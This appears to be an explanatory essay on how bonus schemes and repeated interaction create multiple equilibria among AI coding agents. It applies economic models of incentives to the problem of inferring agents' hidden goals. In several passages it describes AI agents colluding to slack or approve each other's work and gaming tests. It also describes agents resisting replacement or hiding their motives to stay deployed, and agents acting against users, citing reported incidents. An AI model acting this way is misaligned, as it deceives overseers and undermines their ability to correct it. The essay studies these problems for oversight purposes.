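# Multiple equilibria among AI workers and what they allow us to infer about the agents' goals

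## Why incentives alone may not predict what AI workers do

Organizations have begun to give large tasks to teams of AI agents and let the agents divide the work. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An AI worker is an agent with a role in an organization that scores or rewards the agent's results. Shen, Zhu and colleagues built a software team of roughly this kind for their experiments in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). A project manager splits a specification into tickets, coding agents write the pieces in a shared codebase, and each coding agent asks another to approve its piece.

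In a team of AI workers, the best action for one agent often depends on what the others do. For example, thorough testing raises an agent's score more when the reviewer is strict than when the reviewer approves everything. The same scoring rule may therefore support one equilibrium in which all the agents work carefully and another in which they all do slack work, so knowing the rule exactly isn't enough to predict which will occur. This is a nuisance for managers and a bigger problem for anyone trying to infer the agents' goals from their actions.

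### Comparing agents with their incentives

That inference has become a practical matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. In 2026 it called for independent investigations of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* lists the questions METR wants investigators to ask, including which "motives" drove the misbehavior, how training and deployment produced them, and whether different copies of a model colluded.

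Here, an agent has its own goals if it pursues aims beyond the rewards the organization set, such as protecting another agent's score or preventing its own replacement. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, think it plausible that agents in delegated systems develop such goals, though some of the evidence they cite comes from simulations in which a model is threatened with replacement. These goals matter even when we can observe the agents' behavior. The essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behavior in training can come from different motivations and lead to very different behavior once the system is at work. For example, an agent that games a test out of narrow habit will probably go on gaming similar tests, while one that games it in order to gain power later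 may do something new when it gets the chance.

The obvious way to look for such goals is to work out what the agents would do if they cared only about the rewards the organization attaches to their results, then compare this incentive-only prediction with what they did. The comparison is useful even if real agents care about other things. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers build AI agents to achieve objectives, which makes economists' models look like a good fit, but they add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". If agents give up some of their rewards to do something else, the rewards do not explain that choice, and a goal of their own becomes one possible explanation.

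A hidden goal is only one possible explanation when AI workers don't do what their incentives predict. *Why did my model do that*, a discussion of how to diagnose misbehavior in models, describes a case in which all the evidence on a model's odd behavior was consistent with confusion about what the user wanted, but that explanation was still far from established. A team can also produce a bad result that none of its members wanted. Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents running the same model on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals and worse on the developer's guidelines for behavior. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored 2.27 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, even after the researchers excluded every case in which an agent refused the task. The researchers think the gap arose because agents focused on narrow sub-problems, lost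 sight of the wider constraints, and failed to correct one another, an explanation that doesn't involve hidden goals.

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) compared language models' choices with and without descriptions of the characters they were playing. Each model played all four parts (an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen) in 53 environmental policy scenarios, with two possible actions for each part. To test whether the agents were following the payoffs, the researchers computed which combinations of actions left no player with a reason to change its own action. In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favored a polluting outcome. When the prompt described each character's motivations, the models almost never reached that outcome, even when they were also given the full payoff table. With only the table, two Qwen models reached it 65 to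 90 percent of the time, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

The comparison can reveal a large departure from incentives, but here the departure came mostly from a few sentences about character that the experimenters had written. Those sentences were also instructions, so an agent that follows them has not shown a goal of its own. Anyone who wants to subtract the effect of incentives first needs to specify which incentives they mean.

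### Prompt, training and survival

People use the word for at least three things when the worker is an AI, and the three can pull apart.

One incentive is the objective in the agent's prompt. A coding agent's prompt might tell it to get the highest score it can and explain how the organization calculates the score. The agent can read this and reason about it, much as an employee can with a bonus scheme. The organization can change this incentive immediately by rewriting the prompt, without changing the underlying model.

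The reward used in training differs from an incentive on the job. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores the results of the model's behavior and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. This usually happens before the agent starts its job, and often on other tasks. The model does not receive the score as an employee receives pay. *Reward is not the optimization target* says that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and argues that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal as their main aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* leaves the question more open. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a rating from another model. Several kinds of agent could earn the maximum reward: one that wants the reward, one that wants long-term power and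 behaves well in order to be deployed, and one that has no overall aim, only a collection of narrow habits that happen to score well. If so, even full knowledge of the training reward would not reveal what the trained agent wants.

What AI workers do may also depend on the rule that decides which agents the organization keeps, copies or retires. Developers test a model before they deploy it, and may retrain or drop it based on the results. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a test in which this rule and the training reward favor opposite actions. Developers credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that seeks reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An agent that seeks to stay in use declines, which keeps its motives hidden. Selection by copying can also shape a population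 whose members have no goals. Hadfield and Koh recount a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish the machines that multiply fastest from the others, those machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero.

The examples from here on use the prompt objective. The organization tells each agent how it computes the score and instructs the agent to maximize it, and the payoffs in the tables are expected scores. An experimenter can state this incentive exactly and vary it at will, which is harder to do with a training history. The drawback is that an agent that ignores its stated score may be acting on a habit left over from training, which is not necessarily a goal.

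### Two coding agents and a bonus

With a single agent, incentives alone usually give one definite prediction. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, a monograph on pay schemes inside firms, observes that a contract with one agent leaves that agent with little more than a decision problem. Suppose, using some of Glover's numbers, that a coding agent's module passes its tests with probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.6 after cursory work, that careful work costs the agent 1, and that the agent earns a bonus whenever its own module passes. Careful work adds 0.2 to the chance of the bonus, so it is worth the cost if the bonus exceeds 5. An overseer who pays 8 and still finds cursory work has learned something, because the bonus does not explain that choice.

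When the bonus depends on two agents, game theory can describe their situation. For its experiments with language models, *Do LLMs Beat Nash* (2026) defines a game as a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own action alone. Two players may be in equilibrium even if both could gain by changing together.

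In the two-agent bonus example, two coding agents each write one module. Each chooses careful or cursory work without seeing the other's choice. The organization deducts 1 from an agent's score for the compute that careful work uses, and cursory work brings no deduction. An agent earns a bonus of size *b* only if its own module passes and the other agent's module fails. The probabilities come from a numerical example of Glover's in which two division managers choose high or low effort; the only change is that coding agents replace the managers.

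| First agent | Second agent | Chance of the bonus (first, second) | Payoffs for any *b* (first, second) | Payoffs at *b* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.1*b* − 1, 0.1*b* − 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| careful | cursory | 0.15, 0 | 0.15*b* − 1, 0 | 1.25, 0 |
| cursory | careful | 0, 0.15 | 0, 0.15*b* − 1 | 0, 1.25 |
| cursory | cursory | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.1*b*, 0.1*b* | 1.5, 1.5 |

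Each payoff is the chance of the bonus times its size, minus the cost of care. The last row is probably the oddest, because two cursory agents earn the bonus as often as two careful ones. The scheme pays an agent for beating the other, and in Glover's figures exactly one of the two modules passes 20 percent of the time in either case. But both modules pass 60 percent of the time if both agents are careful and only 40 percent if both are cursory. The organization therefore pays the same expected bonuses for worse software, and each agent saves the 1 it would have spent on care.

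Take *b* = 15 and check each combination for a profitable change.

- If both agents are careful, each gets 0.5. An agent that switches to cursory work on its own has no chance of the bonus and gets 0. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.
- If both are cursory, each gets 1.5. An agent that switches to careful work on its own raises its chance of the bonus from 0.10 to 0.15, which is worth 0.75, but it pays 1 for the care and ends up with 1.25. This is an equilibrium too.
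- If one is careful and the other cursory, the careful agent gets 1.25 and would get 1.5 by turning cursory. The cursory agent gets 0 and would get 0.5 by turning careful. Either would gain by switching, so this is not an equilibrium.

Careful work by both agents and cursory work by both are equilibria for any bonus *b* between 10 and 20, not just 15. Careful work by both is an equilibrium when 0.1*b* − 1 is at least 0, which means a bonus of 10 or more. Cursory work by both is an equilibrium when 0.1*b* is at least 0.15*b* − 1, which means a bonus of 20 or less. Between 10 and 20, an agent that departs alone from either equilibrium does worse. Below 10, cursory work is best whatever the other agent does, and above 20, careful work is best.

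Glover uses *b* = 10, the smallest bonus at which high effort by both managers is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is weak because each manager gets 0 from working hard and would also get 0 from slacking alone. Glover points out that low effort by both is also an equilibrium, and that both managers prefer it. A reader might dismiss the high-effort equilibrium at *b* = 10 as an accident of the arithmetic, which is a reason to use a larger bonus. One costly remedy Glover mentions is to double the bonus to 20, the top of the range, where high effort is at least as good as low effort whatever the other manager does. The monograph does not give figures for *b* = 15, but they follow from its probabilities.

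An agent's best choice depends on the payoffs and on what it expects the other agent to do. Let *p* be the probability an agent assigns to the other being careful. At *b* = 15, careful work is worth 0.5*p* + 1.25(1 − *p*) and cursory work is worth 1.5(1 − *p*), so the two are equal when *p* is one third. An agent does best to be careful if its *p* is above one third and cursory if it is below. The bonus scheme sets this threshold but doesn't determine *p*. There is also a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, in which each agent randomizes and is careful one time in three, so that neither can gain by doing anything else.

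*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a game has several equilibria, theory alone does not predict which one will occur. Something else has to explain which one the agents reach. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this unpredictability already causes problems in working systems of language-model agents. They write that small changes in prompts or sampling can push the same system into completely different joint behavior, and that one agent may start dividing up the work while another prepares to debate it. They use this problem to argue for their own method, which forces a single outcome, but the problem does not depend on the method.

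Suppose an overseer has set the bonus at 15 and the logs show both coding agents doing cursory work. The overseer can't tell from these logs alone whether the agents are colluding. Each agent does better than it would if both were careful, and the organization does worse, so the agents may have a goal of their own, such as sparing each other the effort of careful work. But two agents that cared only about their own scores would have left exactly the same logs if each expected the other to be cursory. With the same bonus, those two agents would have been careful if each had expected the other to be careful, so the incentives allowed the cursory work but did not require it.

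## How scoring and reward schemes create several equilibria

In the two-agent bonus example, an agent earns its bonus by passing when the other fails. Organizations have a good reason to compare workers this way. Whether the comparison allows joint slacking depends on details that a manager could easily overlook.

### Comparing workers who share the same luck

Suppose two coding agents submit their modules to the same test suite, and half the time the suite is broken and passes everything. When the suite works, a module passes with probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.6 after cursory work. Careful work again costs 1. If the organization pays each agent a bonus whenever its own module passes, care raises the chance of the bonus from 0.8 to 0.9, so the bonus must be at least 10 to cover the cost of care. A careful agent then receives 9 on average, more than half of it for passes recorded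 while the suite was broken.

Now suppose the organization pays an agent only when its module passes and the other's fails. A failure by either agent shows that the suite was working, so the organization no longer pays for passes from a broken suite. The bonus has to rise to 50, because agents seldom earn it, but the average payment to each agent falls from 9 to 4. These figures come from applying example numbers to a model of Glover's, in which a "common shock" sometimes makes both divisions of a firm succeed regardless of effort. In that model, the average cost of relative pay doesn't depend on how often the shock occurs.

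Comparing workers generally saves money when their results are positively correlated, according to a survey by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* The economists Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that with enough workers, the best scheme may need only a worker's own output and the average, rather than a comparison of every pair.

This comparison does not create a second equilibrium. If the other agent is careful, its module seldom fails, and care raises an agent's chance of the bonus only from 0.06 to 0.08. If the other agent is cursory, care raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.16. At a bonus of 50, those gains are worth 1 and 2, so they at least offset the effort of being careful whatever the other agent does. With a slightly larger bonus, careful work is strictly dominant, meaning it is the better choice against either action. Economists call actions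 strategic substitutes when, as here, a worker gains less from an action if others take it too, and strategic complements when the worker gains more.

The two agents would still be better off slacking together, since each gets 6 if both are cursory and 3 if both are careful. But either could then get 7 by turning careful on its own, so joint slacking is not an equilibrium. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If an overseer sees both agents slack under this scheme, their scores do not explain it, at least if the agents don't expect to deal with each other again.

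The two-agent bonus example uses the same payment rule, but its actions are strategic complements. Care adds 0.10 to an agent's chance of the bonus if the other agent is careful and only 0.05 if the other is cursory. The examples differ in how the two agents' results are correlated. In Glover's figures for the two-agent bonus example, a cursory agent's module never passes when a careful agent's module fails. This could happen if tests vary in difficulty and any test easy enough for hasty code is also easy enough for careful code. A cursory agent then can never beat a careful one but can still beat another cursory agent by luck.

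To count the equilibria, an overseer needs to know both the bonus rule and how the agents' results are correlated under each combination of actions. This includes combinations that have never occurred and so don't appear in the logs.

Some schemes that compare agents have only one equilibrium. Fleckinger and colleagues analyze a tournament that always awards one prize and settles ties with a coin toss. If an agent passes with probability 0.8 when it works carefully and 0.6 when it doesn't, and the test suite isn't broken, care raises its chance of winning by 0.1 whatever the other agent does. A prize above 10 therefore makes careful work the dominant strategy.

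### Paying for joint success

An organization can also pay both agents a bonus only if both modules pass. Fleckinger and colleagues find that this works best when one worker's effort helps another succeed, as when two retailers sell products that customers use together. It's also the better choice when the workers' results are negatively correlated.

With the pass probabilities still at 0.8 and 0.6, and the modules passing or failing independently, the smallest team bonus that supports careful work is 6.25. If both agents are careful, each gets 3. If both are cursory, each gets 2.25. An agent that switches to careful work alone gets only 2, because its colleague's module fails 40 percent of the time and the extra care then earns nothing. Cursory work by both agents is therefore also an equilibrium. The game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay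 at their posts.

Unlike in the two-agent bonus example, the agents here prefer the careful equilibrium, but they may still fail to reach it. At a bonus of exactly 6.25, an agent whose colleague is careful gets 3 whether it works or slacks, so even a small chance that the colleague will slack makes slacking the better choice. An overseer who found both agents slacking under a team bonus would have little reason to call it collusion, because slacking leaves the agents worse off too.

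### Why the cheapest scheme often leaves a second equilibrium

Organizations can create this problem by trying to save money, as Demski and Sappington noticed in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (1984). They studied two workers who each have private information about their own productivity. In the version that Glover presents, each division manager knows whether their division's production costs are high or low, but headquarters does not. Headquarters wants more output when costs are low than when they are high. Because the two divisions' costs tend to move together, it can use one manager as a check on the other. A manager who produces little is paid more if the other manager also produces little, since that makes the excuse of high costs more believable.

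The cheapest such scheme makes honest behavior an equilibrium, but it also has a second equilibrium that both managers prefer, in which they always produce the small amount, whatever their true costs. Each manager's low output makes the other's claim of high costs more believable. Two coding agents could do the same by calling every ticket hard if their organization granted extra compute for hard tickets and checked one agent's claims of difficulty against the other's.

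*Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) extends the standard hidden-effort model of one employer and one worker to several workers, and works out when the employer should pay them independently and when it should rank them. The paper assumes that the workers play the equilibrium the employer intends, and closes by discussing problems with that assumption. Glover's numbers for the two-agent bonus example illustrate one of these problems.

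The cause is much the same in each case. To find the cheapest scheme, the organization works out how much each worker must be paid to do good work if the others do too. It doesn't spend money on motivating a worker whose colleagues are slacking, because it doesn't expect them to slack. If careful work is worth less to a worker in that situation, a second equilibrium can survive. Demski and Sappington's solution is to make honesty the best choice for one manager whatever the other does. The other manager then only needs a reason to be honest alongside an honest colleague. This costs more when the managers dislike risk, so an organization may well save money by leaving the second equilibrium in place.

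### Rescuing joint failures

A scheme can also have a second equilibrium because of something outside the payment rule. In another of Glover's examples, two managers run separate projects, with the same success rates and cost of effort as before, and each gets a bonus if their own project succeeds. As with a single agent, any bonus above 5 makes hard work the best choice, so neither manager's best choice depends on what the other does.

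Then headquarters starts to rescue the projects when it sees early on that both are going to fail. It pays to turn both into successes, but it doesn't rescue a single failing project. The managers collect their bonuses on rescued projects too, because the contract depends only on final results.

Hard work now adds less to a manager's chance of a bonus. If the other project fails, the manager gets the bonus anyway, either by succeeding or by being rescued. Effort matters only when the other project succeeds, which happens 80 percent of the time if the other manager works hard. Effort therefore adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the chance of a bonus instead of 0.2, and the smallest bonus at which both managers working hard is an equilibrium rises from 5 to 6.25.

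An organization that repairs its AI workers' joint failures could end up in the same position. Suppose a human engineer patches the release whenever both coding agents' modules fail an early check, and the scoring system then records two passes. If only one module fails, the engineer doesn't patch it, and that module's agent loses its bonus. The table compares the resulting payoffs with those for the team bonus of the same size.

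| First agent | Second agent | Team bonus of 6.25 (first, second) | Individual bonus of 6.25 with rescue (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 3, 3 | 4.25, 4.25 |
| careful | cursory | 2, 3 | 4.5, 4.25 |
| cursory | careful | 3, 2 | 4.25, 4.5 |
| cursory | cursory | 2.25, 2.25 | 4.75, 4.75 |

With the rescue, careful work by both agents is only just an equilibrium, since an agent gets 4.25 whether it stays careful or slacks alone. Cursory work by both is a stronger equilibrium, because an agent that switched to careful work alone would drop from 4.75 to 4.5. A somewhat larger bonus strengthens the careful equilibrium, but the cursory one remains until the bonus reaches about 8.3.

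The gain from careful work is the same in both columns, and in both, an agent's effort makes a difference only if the other module passes. The columns differ in how a colleague's failure affects the agent. Under the team bonus, the agent loses its own bonus when a colleague fails, so the agents prefer to be careful together. Under the rescue, a colleague's failure protects the agent, because failures are repaired when both modules fail, so the agents prefer to slack together.

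This can mislead an overseer who works out the agents' incentives from the written scoring rule. Under that rule, a bonus of 6.25 for one's own passing module makes careful work dominant, because it adds 1.25 to the expected bonus and takes effort worth 1. If the agents all slacked, they would seem to be sacrificing reward, and the overseer might take this as evidence of a hidden goal. But if they had learned about the engineer's habit from earlier releases, they would be following their scores.

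In some cases, no bonus for success can eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone slacks. Glover describes a joint project with three possible outcomes (failure, an intermediate result and success) in which headquarters turns every failure into a success. Counting rescues, the project ends in success 60 percent of the time if both managers work, 50 percent if only one does, and 70 percent if neither does. The rate is highest when neither works because the project then fails, and is rescued, most often. However large the bonus for success, a manager whose colleague slacks does better to slack too. Glover compares such rescues to bank bailouts, which governments are more likely to grant when many banks are in trouble at once.

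### Reviewers who depend on one another's work

Organizations often can't judge specialized work directly, so they have workers on related tasks check one another. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) analyzes why this can fail, with code review as an example. Reviewers learn what to look for by doing their own work, so a reviewer who has slacked can't tell good work from bad.

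In this model, each agent's task has an answer that is either A or B, and closely related tasks tend to have the same answer. An agent that works learns the answer to its task and reports it. An agent that shirks sends an uninformative report. The manager knows the answer to one task, in the manager's own area of expertise, and can pay the agents only according to which reports match.

In an example with two agents, the first agent's task is next to the manager's, and the second agent's task is next to the first's. Neighboring tasks have the same answer 90 percent of the time, and work costs 1. According to the paper's formulas, the cheapest scheme that makes it an equilibrium for both agents to work pays the second agent 2.5 if its report matches the first agent's, and pays the first agent 2.5 if its report matches both the manager's answer and the second agent's report. The review is circular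 because each agent's pay depends on the other's report.

If the first agent shirks, its report is a coin toss. The second agent will match it half the time whether or not it works, so it has no reason to work. If the second agent shirks, working raises the first agent's chance of a bonus from 0.25 to 0.45, which is worth 0.5, half of what the work costs. Both agents shirking is therefore an equilibrium, because neither can rely on the other to produce a report worth matching. Neither does better than if both had worked: the first agent gets about 0.6 instead of 1.0, and the second gets 1.25 either way.

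In the software team built by Shen and colleagues, coding agents approve one another's work. If the organization based the agents' scores on those approvals and had no independent way to check them, the agents could end up approving everything. They would look as if they were covering for one another, and they might be, but an agent that cared only about its own score would also stop reviewing carefully if it expected careless reviews in return.

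Ichihashi and colleagues propose to remove this circularity with a one-way chain of checks. The manager checks the agent whose task is closest to the manager's own expertise, uses that agent's report to check the next agent, and so on outward. No agent's pay depends on anyone further down the chain, so the first agent has a reason to work whatever the others do. The second agent can work this out, so it has a reason to work too. The same reasoning applies to each later agent, so none of them has to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind.

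The chain costs more, raising the expected wage bill in the two-agent case above from about 4.28 to 4.5, or 5 percent. It also ignores the information in the second agent's report about the first agent's work. Because agents are cheaper to check when their tasks are close together and close to what the manager already knows, the manager assigns less unfamiliar work than would otherwise be best. In an example with four agents spread along a line of length 1, the best distance between neighboring tasks shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.16, and the organization learns less about the far end.

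The manager can recover much of this loss by keeping some assignments secret. Most of the time, the manager spreads the agents widely, but occasionally, without telling them, gives two agents nearly the same task and a large bonus if their reports match. An agent never knows whether a colleague can check its answer. As the secret checks become rarer and the bonuses larger, the total cost approaches the lowest possible level. An organization could probably keep such assignments secret from AI workers more easily than from people who socialize with each other, although a shared codebase or message channel might reveal them.

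Another option is to have a single supervising agent check the work. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a supervisor that sees the workers' output more clearly the more effort it spends, and that needs its own incentives to spend it. The paper's agents are closer to reinforcement learning systems than to language models alone. It assumes that AI agents respond to rewards and penalties by optimizing, and like the other models here, it can show what follows from that assumption but can't show that the assumption is true.

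### Lasting differences between similar firms

If one set of incentives can support both good and bad work, similar organizations should sometimes settle into different practices and keep them. Research on human firms has found many differences that look like this. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) reviews studies of productivity in seemingly similar firms and plants. Within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one.

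These plants may differ in ways that the data miss, so studies of nearly identical workplaces provide better evidence. One study compared 41 operating units in a single company's food division. The units used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for similar customers. The best unit was three times as productive as the worst, and still twice as productive after the researchers adjusted for the local labor market, the age of the equipment, product quality and several other factors.

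The differences also last, though their measured persistence depends on how plants are weighted. Among US plants in the top fifth of their industries in 1972, 75 percent were in the top two fifths five years later if plants with more employees count for more. If every plant counts equally, the figure is 47 percent, compared with 40 percent if the surviving plants were reshuffled at random. In Britain, the productivity gap among a fixed group of surviving manufacturers shrank by more than half between 1982 and 1991 but was still large.

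The economist Harvey Leibenstein suggested that poorly performing firms might be stuck in an equilibrium where everyone defects, while better firms had learned to cooperate. Gibbons and Henderson take the idea seriously but note that neither Leibenstein's work nor the models that followed explained how a firm gets stuck or learns to cooperate.

Gibbons and Henderson list four more ordinary reasons why a firm might not copy a better one. Its managers may not know that they are behind. They may know it but not know what to do, because much of the relevant skill is hard to put into words. They may have too little to gain from changing. Or they may be trying hard and still fail to get the organization to go along. Gibbons and Henderson are most interested in this last case, and their companion article, *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012), gives Toyota as an example.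 Many carmakers struggled for years to imitate Toyota even though people had written more than 300 books about it, so simple ignorance is a poor explanation for their difficulty.

Firms may fail to copy each other's practices for reasons other than multiple equilibria. Many of these practices rest on informal understandings, which hold only as long as people value their future dealings with each other, and which may be harder to maintain in some firms than in others. Workers may also be willing to cooperate but not know what cooperation would involve. The drug company Merck asked its researchers to behave almost like academics, and it took many years to work out what that meant in practice.

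Even identical firms could end up with different productivity without any of them being stuck in a bad equilibrium. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by the economist Sylvain Chassang in which a manager must learn which of a worker's actions are productive. To keep the worker from faking effort, the manager must threaten to stop investing for a while after a bad result, and sometimes has to do so when the worker was only unlucky. These pauses discourage further search, so each manager and worker stop once they have found something that works well enough, and chance decides which actions they find first. Some pairs end up permanently less productive than others, even though all of them played the best equilibrium available from the start.

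We can't distinguish between these explanations with the available evidence. Firms do not adopt their practices at random, and Gibbons and Henderson warn that this limits any causal claim. Most of these studies also do not hold incentives fixed, which makes it harder to infer multiple equilibria from them. Gibbons and Henderson tabulate the practices that seven studies associate with high-performing workplaces, and all seven lists include incentive pay. Some of the productive firms may be reaching a better equilibrium under the same incentives as their rivals, but others are just paying their workers differently.

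## How repeated dealings add cooperative and collusive outcomes

In the two-agent bonus example, a bonus above 20 rules out joint slacking if the agents work together only once. If they write modules side by side every day and each can see how the other worked, joint slacking can be an equilibrium even at bonuses far above 20.

At a bonus of 25, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 1.5 per round if both are careful and 2.5 if both are cursory. If only one is careful, it gets 2.75 and the other gets 0.

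Suppose the agents play this game round after round with no fixed end. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point two rounds away is worth 0.81. The discount factor can also reflect the chance that the project will end. An agent that values every round equally, but expects a 10 percent chance that the project will end after each one, behaves as if δ were 0.9.

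Suppose both agents do cursory work as long as both have always done so, and switch to careful work forever once either has been careful. An agent that breaks the pattern gains 0.25 in that round, because it gets 2.75 instead of 2.5. From then on both agents are careful, and it gets 1.5 instead of 2.5. With a discount factor of δ, losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing δ + δ² + δ³ + … today, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Cursory work is therefore sustainable if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.25, which means δ must be at least 0.2.

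For any bonus *b* above 20, the gain from breaking the pattern is 0.05*b* − 1, and the loss in each later round is still 1. The agents can sustain joint slacking if

δ ≥ 1 − 20/*b*.

The threat is credible because careful work is each agent's best choice when it expects the other to be careful. No threat could be harsher, since an agent can guarantee itself at least 1.5 by working carefully. Agents below the threshold therefore can't sustain constant joint slacking under any rule.

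Larger bonuses raise the threshold only slowly. To deter agents with a discount factor of 0.9, the organization would need a bonus above 200. Each agent would then collect about 20 per round on average for careful work that costs it 1.

### The folk theorem

Constant slacking is only one of the outcomes that repetition adds. The folk theorem is a general result about these outcomes, so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Friedman (1971) proved one version in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a stronger one in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

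The theorem concerns the players' average payoffs over the whole repeated game, with later rounds discounted. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the single-round outcomes produces it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

For two players, the theorem covers every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. For each pair, if the players are patient enough (their discount factor exceeds some threshold below 1), the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player would gain by abandoning its strategy at any point, even after someone has broken the pattern, so players would carry out any threats they rely on.

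Friedman's version of the folk theorem covers payoffs that are better for everyone than some equilibrium of the single-round game, and players punish a deviation by switching to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin allow for harsher punishments. In their two-player proof, after a deviation, each player acts to make the other's best possible payoff as low as possible for a set number of rounds, and then both go back to the original pattern. If either player refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts over.

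With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin also require that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4, because nobody can hurt one player without hurting all three. Three AI workers whose payoffs depend only on a shared team score would be in a similar position.

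At a bonus of 25, the two coding agents don't face this restriction. Each has a minimax payoff of 1.5, which is also what it gets when both are always careful. If both are careful in some fraction *f* of rounds and cursory in the rest, each averages about 2.5 − *f*. Sufficiently patient agents can sustain any such fraction, so an overseer could explain careful work in 10 percent of rounds or in 90 percent by the same bonus. They can also sustain unequal arrangements, in which one agent averages almost 2.6 while the other gets barely more than 1.5.

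When agents are patient and observe one another, a prediction based only on their incentives rules out very little. The overseer can infer that neither agent will average less than 1.5, but not how often either will work carefully. The theorem also doesn't imply that all these outcomes are equally likely.

### Workers who hold each other to careful work

An organization can benefit from the same kind of threat. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997) showed that a team that repeats a task may need weaker bonuses, because its members give each other reasons to work.

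Glover illustrates this with two managers who share a project. It succeeds 80 percent of the time if both work hard, 40 percent if only one does, and 30 percent if neither does. Working hard reduces a manager's payoff by 1. In a single round, headquarters must pay each manager 2.5 for success to make hard work a best response to a colleague who works hard. At that bonus, it is also an equilibrium for both to slack, but each manager then gets 0.75 instead of the 1 they would get if both worked hard.

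If the managers work together for two rounds, headquarters can lower the first round's bonus to 2. A manager who slacks alone in that round gets 0.8 instead of 0.6. But the colleague can respond by slacking in the second round, when the bonus is 2.5, which leaves the first manager with 0.75 instead of 1. A manager who doesn't discount the second round therefore loses more by slacking early (0.25) than they gain (0.2). Headquarters saves money because the second round has two equilibria, which the managers can use as a reward and a punishment.

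The threat may not work. The colleague also loses by carrying it out, and Glover acknowledges the objection that managers who normally choose the better equilibrium might not switch to the worse one after a disappointment. The lower bonus leaves the managers just as well off if both slack in the first round, so the organization has to hope they don't do that.

When the relationship has no fixed end, Glover's formula gives a bonus of about 2.04 for managers with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 2.5 for managers who care only about the present. Headquarters saves less than it might have hoped when one manager's effort can replace the other's. If the project succeeds 70 percent of the time when only one manager works, very patient managers require a bonus of 5 instead of 2, because at lower bonuses they prefer to take turns working, as Glover says students do on group projects.

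*Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies how organizations can design explicit bonuses to exploit these long-term dealings. As Glover presents their result, paying workers for joint success is best when they are patient enough, even though relative pay is better at removing shared luck. Glover's own two-round example shows the tradeoff. Each manager's project succeeds 90 percent of the time with hard work and 80 percent without it, but a common shock sometimes makes both projects succeed regardless. If the shock occurs 10 percent of the time, paying each manager over the two rounds costs 15.59 under a scheme that relies on mutual monitoring and 18 under relative pay. If it occurs 30 percent of the time, mutual monitoring costs 20.82 and relative pay still costs 18.

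Patience can therefore help or hurt the organization. Patient agents can hold each other to careful work or to slacking, and the payment rule affects which they prefer.

### What makes the threats weaker

A known last round can remove the threats. Suppose the two coding agents have a bonus of 25 and know that round 50 is the last. Both will be careful in that round, whatever happened before, because no round follows it. Neither can then use round 50 to reward or punish the other's choice in round 49, so both will be careful in round 49 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

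This argument depends on the single-round game having only one equilibrium. At a bonus of 15 it has two, so the agents can choose between them in the last round based on earlier behavior, like Glover's managers. The argument also requires each agent to be sure that the other follows its incentives. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long enough game between two players, even a tiny chance that a player is "crazy", for example because it retaliates against its own interest, can support almost any outcome of the endless game, depending on the kind of craziness. An AI worker with odd habits from training could create that doubt.

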